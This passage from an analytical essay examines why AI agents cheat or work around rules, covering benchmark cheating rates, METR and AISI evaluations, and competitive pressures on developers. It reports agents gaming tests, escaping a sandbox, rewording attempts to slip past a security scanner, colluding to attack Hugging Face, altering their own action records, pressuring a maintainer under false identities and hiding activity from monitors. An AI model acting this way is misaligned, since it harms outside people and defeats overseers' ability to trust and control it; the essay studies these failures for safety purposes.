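| Several submissions | Software projects | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |
| A way to end the run | Software projects | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
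| A way to end the run | Software projects | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The wording did not significantly change how well the models did on the ordinary short problems, so developers could get that improvement with almost no loss of performance. It helped much less on the software projects, where agents work for longer and have more tools. A developer who tested a prompt only on short problems would have badly overestimated how well it works.

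The strictest prompt covers a wider class of shortcuts than the looser ones, asks the agent to judge the tests, and gives it something else to do. The experiment can't show which of these differences mattered, but the last two rows of the table suggest that having something else to do matters a lot. In the main experiments, an agent had to continue for a fixed number of turns while the system reported its failures, even though the prompt told it to stop. The team then let agents end the run by submitting a short message that flagged the task for a human. GPT-5's cheating fell by five-sixths, with only a small loss on ordinary tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

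GPT-5's cheating, then, depended heavily on the lack of an acceptable way to finish. Flagging the task probably gave it a permitted option that was good enough, and a satisficer stops looking once it finds one.

Extra attempts had less effect. Allowing agents up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure, raised the average cheating rate by only five percentage points, from 33% to 38%. If every submission had an independent 33% chance of being a successful cheat, ten submissions would include at least one 98% of the time. The much smaller increase suggests that cheating depends mostly on the particular combination of model and task. A model that doesn't cheat on its first submission for a task usually doesn't cheat on later ones either.

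Agents cheated more on impossible tasks whose original versions were easier. In Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, by contrast, harder puzzles drew more cheating. The impossible tasks had no honest solution, so difficulty could only affect how hard it was to cheat, and an agent has to understand a large codebase before it can find a way to cheat.

Giving agents more tools increased cheating on the software projects and, for most models, on the short problems too. In some cases the cheating rate rose even though ordinary performance fell. Zhong and colleagues suspect that tools make the models more inclined to cheat because developers mostly train them with tools, rather than because more tools give them more options.

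### Cheating on long tasks

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored cheating.

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and excluding them gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. Other evidence led it to believe that the model was not far ahead of its competitors, so the largest figure probably reflects how much cheating raises scores on these tasks more than it reflects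 the model's abilities.

METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, but it didn't publish a rate. The wide gap between the estimates shows that the model cheated on long tasks. Once METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of these tasks, which means that the model had tried to cheat in every run on them. Earlier models also cheated on long tasks. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more.

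METR counts both exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies the task disallows as cheating, so its definition includes plain disobedience as well as workarounds. In one example, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about tests it wasn't supposed to see. METR also says that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats, which fits the ImpossibleBench results.

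Long tasks give an agent more time to search for a way around a rule, but they also make it more likely to forget the rule, and it can then break the rule without searching. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes both problems in a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The model was worse at remembering instructions late in a long run, and training it to remember them kept its behaviour within bounds for longer.

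Two other cases involved real barriers. In the first, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them to GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, which could have been a misunderstanding because the two instructions conflicted. But it was running in a sandbox, a closed environment that blocked external access, and it spent an hour finding a way out. Earlier models had given up on this part of the task because they found no way out. They may therefore have seemed obedient more because they searched poorly than because they respected the barrier.

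In the other case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner blocked its first attempt, so the model changed its method to keep the scanner from recognizing it. It told the user, and wrote in its own reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner. This is a very clear example of a nearest unblocked strategy, because the second attempt had the same aim as the first and differed only in the feature that the scanner detected.

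OpenAI gives no rates for either behaviour. Before restoring limited access to the model, it added monitoring that covers a whole run instead of single actions, because each step of a workaround can look acceptable on its own. It reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

### A check that nobody was running

In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR and a researcher from Redwood Research reconstructed the agents' motives from about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. About 95% of the agents were copies of a highly persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol running without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity.

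OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string as proof. The instructions made clear that no other method would count. But the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness.

The agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. If "usually" means more than half, and the agents were spread evenly across the benchmark, those with impossible tasks were at least one and a half times as likely to start looking as those with possible ones. This is a rough lower limit because METR doesn't report separate rates for the two groups.

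OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Within hours they worked out how to produce the correct strings without using the specified weakness. They could have submitted these for full marks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that another model would read the record of their actions and reject any string obtained in the wrong way, though OpenAI was not running such a check.

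Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to make a forbidden solution look permitted. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, and others tried to alter the records of their own actions. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks their main motive was to find out how the scoring worked, and that stealing answers mattered less.

The pattern resembles Yudkowsky's story about heroin. Once the agents thought that the easiest cheat would score nothing, they moved to the next option that might work, which did far more harm. The resemblance applies only to how they searched for something that would pass the inspection they imagined. They knew that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, so they were simply disobeying their instructions. Nobody ran the same agents without the belief that the easiest cheat would score nothing, so we can't tell how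 much of the escalation that belief caused.

Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. This share can't be read as the chance that any given agent will join an attack, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and METR's records come almost entirely from those that had found the board. Some agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions, because OpenAI had trained the models to cooperate with other agents in certain situations.

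Communication also makes rare workarounds much more dangerous. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a workaround. The chance that at least one does is about 11%. If the agents can't communicate, about 0.12 of them will use it on average. If the discoverer tells everyone and everyone uses it, the average rises to about 136, even though no agent searches any harder.

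METR acknowledges that its account is uncertain. The records were so long that it relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. The copies made errors and sometimes adopted the point of view of the agents in the records, which may have made the agents' reasoning look better than it was.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

In another test that month, the instructions left a gap. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the investigation found no resulting harm.

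AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Neither condition applies to the public versions.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 21% of AISI's 43 runs of Mythos 5 and 3% of its 35 runs of GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference is less reliable than it looks, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and reused what earlier ones had left behind.

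According to OpenAI, the prompt told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. It did not tell them to leave the rest of the internet alone. AISI had thought that models with alignment training wouldn't need that instruction. A list of permitted targets protects other systems only if the agent treats every unlisted system as forbidden.

It is therefore hard to say which kind of failure this was. An agent that believed the whole internet was part of the exercise would have misunderstood its task, and AISI found mixed evidence on whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. But when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests it at least knew that other people would object.

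A different incident looks much more like a mistake. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models accidentally had internet access during a test by the security company Irregular. They broke into a real website with the same name as the fictional company they were supposed to attack. The models may have been trying to follow the rule exactly. Weaker search or a different name for the fictional company would probably have made the break-in less likely.

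In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within its scope. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models toward more transgressive methods, which fits the ExploitGym case and the effect of letting GPT-5 stop. But agents also took unsanctioned actions in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. A permitted solution therefore reduces the pressure on an agent but doesn't guarantee that the agent will look for that solution first.

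### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

In the most recent comparison, published on 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that month, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that the target depends on.

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes the company as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. It also reports that Astra was much less likely to get round controls in browsing and office work.

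Both sets of results can be true. Training may have taught Astra to respect the kinds of boundary that OpenAI tests but not others, as one would expect if the improvements worked partly as patches. A simpler explanation is that Astra is better at hacking. The earlier models may have been just as willing to attack but less able to carry out an attack.

OpenAI also warns that its alignment results are limited because the model may recognize when someone is testing it. In June, METR said it was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since worse tendencies would probably show up too. If later models appeared to misbehave much less, METR would be concerned that they had learned to avoid detection.

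### Whether stronger search is the cause

GPT-5.6 Sol's results across tests show how much the set-up matters. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested on its cyber evaluations tried to cheat at least occasionally, and gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test of GPT-5.6 Sol | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge with open internet access | Any unsanctioned action against real people or organizations | 3% |
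| METR's software tasks | Exploiting bugs in the test environment or using disallowed strategies | Not published, but higher than for any other public model in the same set-up |
| Cyber evaluations | An attempt at an out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% |
| OpenAI's comparison with Astra | Going beyond the authorized target | 48% |

The highest published rate for nominally the same model is about 16 times the lowest. A difference between two models in two different tests is therefore almost no evidence of how hard either one searches.

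Comparing models within one test is better, but newer models differ from older ones in many ways at once. OpenAI's long-running model, which OpenAI had trained specifically to persist, kept trying at a barrier where its predecessors stopped. That training could have made it search harder, made it less willing to accept a refusal, or both. Cheating fell between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its successors, which shows that changes in training can outweigh a gain in capability.

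The incidents are also a selected sample. AISI noticed its own because of unusual network traffic, and only then reviewed all 122 runs. The review provides a proper rate for that challenge, but AISI would be unlikely to have published such a detailed count if nothing had gone wrong. It is now checking past evaluations for similar unnoticed behaviour. That check could show that the problem is older than it seems and that the apparent rise in 2026 partly reflects closer attention.

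None of these studies varies only how much an agent searches while an explicit rule is in place. Zhong and colleagues come closest, since they gave the same models more attempts at the same tasks. But the extra attempts came with feedback that the agent's honest solution had failed, and each model's reasoning effort stayed fixed. Helff and colleagues varied reasoning effort within a single model and found more shortcuts, but they had not forbidden the shortcut.

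ImpossibleBench could be used for the missing experiment, because its tasks and code are public. Under the strictest wording, GPT-5 cheated on about 1% of the short conflicting problems, or roughly one of 103. Suppose an operator ran every problem 100 times without feedback and kept any run that passed. If GPT-5 has an independent 1% chance of cheating on each run of each problem, the operator would keep a cheat on about 63% of the problems. If it always cheats on one problem and never on the others, the figure would stay at about 1%. The small effect of repeated submissions suggests something closer to the second case, but those submissions came from a single run in which the agent could see its earlier attempts, and fresh runs might vary much more.

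## Will competition push agents toward stronger search?

Developers largely decide how hard their agents search. They can train an agent to persist or to stop and ask for help, and they can let it produce one answer or a thousand. But developers also compete, and several writers expect competition to push them all in the same direction. Applied to search strength, the argument has four premises:

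- An agent that searches harder earns more for whoever runs it.
- Milder designs, such as quantilizers, perform worse.
- Customers or rivals reward the better performance.
- Nothing else stops developers from moving toward stronger search.

If all four are true, the intermediate search strength in Goldilocks' Law could exist but not last, because a developer who stopped there would lose business to one whose agents searched harder.

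### Tools, agents and natural selection

Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* replies to Holden Karnofsky, who suggested in 2011 that advanced AI could work as a tool. In his sense, a tool calculates which action would score highest and shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with routes. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought a tool could be extraordinarily useful and far safer.

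Gwern replies that people who approve every action slow the system down. If a human check takes up half the time of each trading decision, no improvement to the software can make the process more than twice as fast. The human may also stop contributing anything useful. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided the games.

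Gwern also expects agents to become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which outside resources to use. An agent can do anything a tool can, since it can always decline to act, so it should never do worse once it has enough data to learn when acting helps. Gwern lists one dissenter, Eric Drexler, who argues that narrow tools will win out economically.

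These arguments are mainly about who carries out the action, and Karnofsky's tool may search just as hard as his agent. But an agent that picks its own data, computing time and resources searches in more places. The point about agents never doing worse also applies to search strength. A system that can compare 10,000 options can always stop at 100, so the extra capacity should never lower its score. The extra capacity can still lower the true value if the score is only a proxy, as Gao and colleagues found.

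*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that the conditions for natural selection apply to AI systems and that selection often favours selfish traits. Selfish traits here are those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. For example, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps people build more intelligent AIs that they understand less well.

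An equation from George Price's *Selection and Covariance*, which appears among Hendrycks's references, makes it clear when selection would favour stronger search. If new systems inherit a trait *z* unchanged, and *w* is the number of successors each system has, then

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/average *w*

Selection favours stronger search only if the agents that search harder also spread more widely. Suppose three agents search with strengths of 4, 7 and 10 bits, and developers make one, two and three successors of them. The average strength rises from 7 bits to 8. If customers dislike the strongest agent's workarounds, and developers therefore make two, three and one successors instead, the average falls to 6.5 bits. Hendrycks's argument therefore depends on the premise about customers and rivals and can't replace it.

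Yudkowsky's worry about patches also concerns short-term incentives. Christiano, who expected reasonable people to work on better designs, wrote on Arbital that he suspected Yudkowsky doubted such people exist. The competition argument applies even to reasonable developers. A careful developer might expect a patch to fail eventually and still choose it, because a redesign would take a year and a rival is about to release a product.

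### Whether stronger search earns more

Agents can now complete much longer tasks than they could two years ago. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 60 minutes and that of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. Time horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In March, a METR correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

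METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Its June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how it counted cheating. Even a reliable trend would be weak evidence about search, because a model's time horizon gets longer when its first idea improves as well as when it tries more ideas.

In one commercial example, YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one that used reinforcement learning and considered the later effects of its recommendations. Gwern quotes the lead researcher, who said in 2019 that this was YouTube's largest single-launch improvement in two years. The researcher explained that the system could "lead the users toward a different state" instead of recommending familiar content.

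MONA would remove this advantage, because it gives an action no credit for its later results. But the advantage was measured by the company's own metric. If YouTube wants satisfied users but measures watch time, a system that changes users' tastes to keep them watching might be reward hacking.

Developers also train agents specifically to persist, as OpenAI did with its long-running model. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It adds that companies build agents because doing so makes business sense and their users want them.

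The benefits of more search usually diminish, though. Gwern gives an example from queueing theory, in which the longest expected delay is much shorter if people join the better of two randomly chosen queues than if they join one at random. Letting them choose among three or more adds comparatively little. Similarly, most of the gain in the quantilizer example with evenly spread scores came from the first 3.3 bits.

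Search also costs money. Gwern notes that a network trained only to minimize error will spend as long as possible on every problem. Engineers therefore penalize it for each extra step, so it learns to stop once it has a good answer. The right penalty depends on the price of computing and the value of a better answer.

Price competition can therefore make agents stop searching earlier. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI advertised that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. But cost limits search least on valuable, difficult tasks, where customers will pay for a long search and honest solutions may be rare. It also limits search less as computing gets cheaper.

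### What mild designs cost

The evidence that mild designs perform worse depends heavily on how performance is measured. Farquhar and colleagues' MONA-trained coding model and Carey's quantilizers both did better than ordinary optimizers at what the researchers actually wanted. Letting GPT-5 hand impossible tasks to a human also reduced its performance on ordinary tasks only slightly.

The researchers could see these benefits because they had a second, more trustworthy measure that the agents weren't trained on. A company that compares two agents on the proxy alone sees only that the milder agent scores lower. Competition may therefore drive out mild designs even when they would serve customers better. Developers can avoid this mistake by paying for better measurements, but a rival that doesn't may look just as good on the published scores.

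A quantilizer needs many samples, and an agent based on Cohen and colleagues' imitator spends time waiting for a person. Both are drawbacks on any measure. MONA would miss some good strategies, and these may be the most valuable ones in research, where customers want ideas they haven't had themselves.

### What customers reward

Business customers have reasons to avoid agents that ignore instructions, and OpenAI seems to expect them to pay for obedience. Bloomberg reports that the company promoted GPT-6.2 Astra partly by saying that it follows users' directions more closely when making slides, documents and spreadsheets. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI's choices are only indirect evidence of what customers refuse to buy.

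Developers have sometimes reduced measured cheating while making their models more capable, as Anthropic did after Claude Sonnet 3.7. If customers rewarded only stronger search, developers would have had less reason to do this. But the conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that some improvements may be limited to the behaviour a developer measures.

Customers can penalize only the workarounds they notice. Gwern points out that raters of answers from OpenAI's earlier models were easily fooled by writing that was fluent but wrong, or that was beyond their own knowledge. If an agent uses a workaround in 10% of jobs and customers notice a fifth of these, they see a rate of 2%. A patch that removes only the noticeable cases makes the agent look perfectly honest, although it still uses a workaround in 8% of jobs. A rival who removes every workaround looks no better to customers, which is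 the same incentive that worried Yudkowsky.

A company can benefit from stronger search even if it never sells the agent, because it can use the agent for its own AI research. It would then have no outside customers to complain about workarounds. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that their employees have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

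### Who pays for a workaround

Whether a developer has reason to stop at an intermediate strength depends on who pays when the agent does harm. The quantilizer example, where guaranteed performance was 100 − 50*q* − *k*/*q*, shows how much this can matter. Suppose the developer bears only a share *s* of the hidden cost *k* and other people bear the rest. The developer does best by maximizing

100 − 50*q* − *sk*/*q*

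The best choice is then *q* = √(*sk*/50). The table uses *k* = 0.5 and assumes that harm reaches its upper limit.

| Share of harm the developer bears | Chosen *q* | Strength, in bits | Average score | Total harm | Score minus total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 3.3 | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 25% | 0.05 | 4.3 | 97.5 | 10 | 87.5 |
| 4% | 0.02 | 5.6 | 99 | 25 | 74 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 6.6 | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |

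A developer who bears all the harm stops at 3.3 bits of search. One who bears 1% of it goes to 6.6 bits, which adds 4.5 points to the score and 45 to the harm. The developer still gains because others bear nearly all the extra harm.

Stronger competition has the same effect as the developer bearing a smaller share of the harm. If each point of score becomes four times as valuable to the developer, perhaps because most customers choose whichever agent ranks first, the best *q* halves and the harm doubles, just as they would if the developer's share fell to a quarter of its previous level.

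When a coding agent skips failing tests, the customer gets faulty software and may switch suppliers, so the developer eventually bears part of the harm. But when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, much of the harm fell on an outside company. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

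Courts and regulators could make developers bear more of these costs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes an investigation of several leading AI companies by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition regulator. A White House task force is also considering whether and how existing liability laws could hold such companies accountable.

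Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. If its agents did $100 trillion of damage, the company could bear at most about 1.25% of the cost, which is close to the bottom row of the table. Its executives and employees would live through the disaster too, so they have a personal reason for caution beyond the company's financial losses.

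### What has held developers back

Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of very bad outcomes "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents, but expects competitive pressure to remain. Some developers did slow down in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In September, it stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

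Before the September pause ended, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorized behaviour. A company withheld a more persistent agent because of its behaviour, which contradicts the premise that nothing stops the drift. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI made it less persistent or only better at staying within its limits.

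The pauses put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. If task lengths keep doubling every 89 days, a rival that keeps working gains about 9% in task length during an 11-day pause and about 48% during a 50-day delay. These figures probably overstate the disadvantage, since OpenAI kept working on its models and security in the meantime.

When OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, most of the changes it described were to the agents' environment. It had cut off internet access and fixed flaws that teams of its own agents had found while trying to escape, The Straits Times reports. METR and Redwood Research had also found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Better containment reduces the harm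 a workaround can do, but it doesn't make the agent search less for one.

Some changes may outlast the pauses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and uses safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use). The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. But employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

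Anthropic's record in 2026 is mixed. In February, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that contains its main safety commitments, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the kind of change we would expect if the competition argument is right. In November, though, a spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

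In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for external evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Coordination could help with the problem revealed by Anthropic's February policy, because a company that slows down loses less of its lead if its rivals slow down too.

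Later that month, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord*, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties or supervising agency.

On 3 December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors could uncover workarounds that customers miss, but their findings would affect competition only if customers or regulators learned of them. The controls don't appear to apply to the wider AI industry, as Baker Botts notes, so any delay the accord causes could benefit a developer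 outside it.

### A common limit on training

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested something stricter. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers agree on limits and commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a specified milestone. The limits would depend partly on log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For a text of *N* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

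log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*(each token, given the earlier ones)

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91 on OpenAI's own test data, where a lower score means better predictions. Models began to solve long-standing open mathematics problems consistently at around 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.68 and 0.70.

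Pachocki published these figures even though they show competitors where OpenAI stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure and calls the measure a good candidate for tracking progress. He also quotes someone at METR who considers it much better than computing power alone, because more efficient use of computing appears to account for much of the acceleration in AI research.

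Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that the scores aren't comparable between companies because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict the same 100 words equally well, with a total log-probability of −91. If one company divides the words into 130 tokens and the other into 182, their scores are 0.70 and 0.50. Dividing by the number of words or characters instead would correct this, but companies also use different test data.

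It is also unclear who would accept such a limit. Hindustan Times asks whether Anthropic, now a publicly traded company, would accept it, and whether developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would too.

Even a perplexity limit that everyone accepted would restrict search only indirectly. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges, including that step-by-step reasoning makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Two companies could stop at the same perplexity, and one could then do ten times as much reinforcement learning as the other or draw a thousand times as many answers. In the worked example on search, the limit would restrict the generator but not the number of options drawn.

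Developers would then probably compete on whatever the limit left out, as companies often do when a government outlaws a profitable strategy. Pachocki's proposal could prevent this, since it mentions "other measurements" besides perplexity. These could include the amount of reinforcement learning and the number of answers a system may draw for each task, which developers can measure far more easily than bits of optimization.
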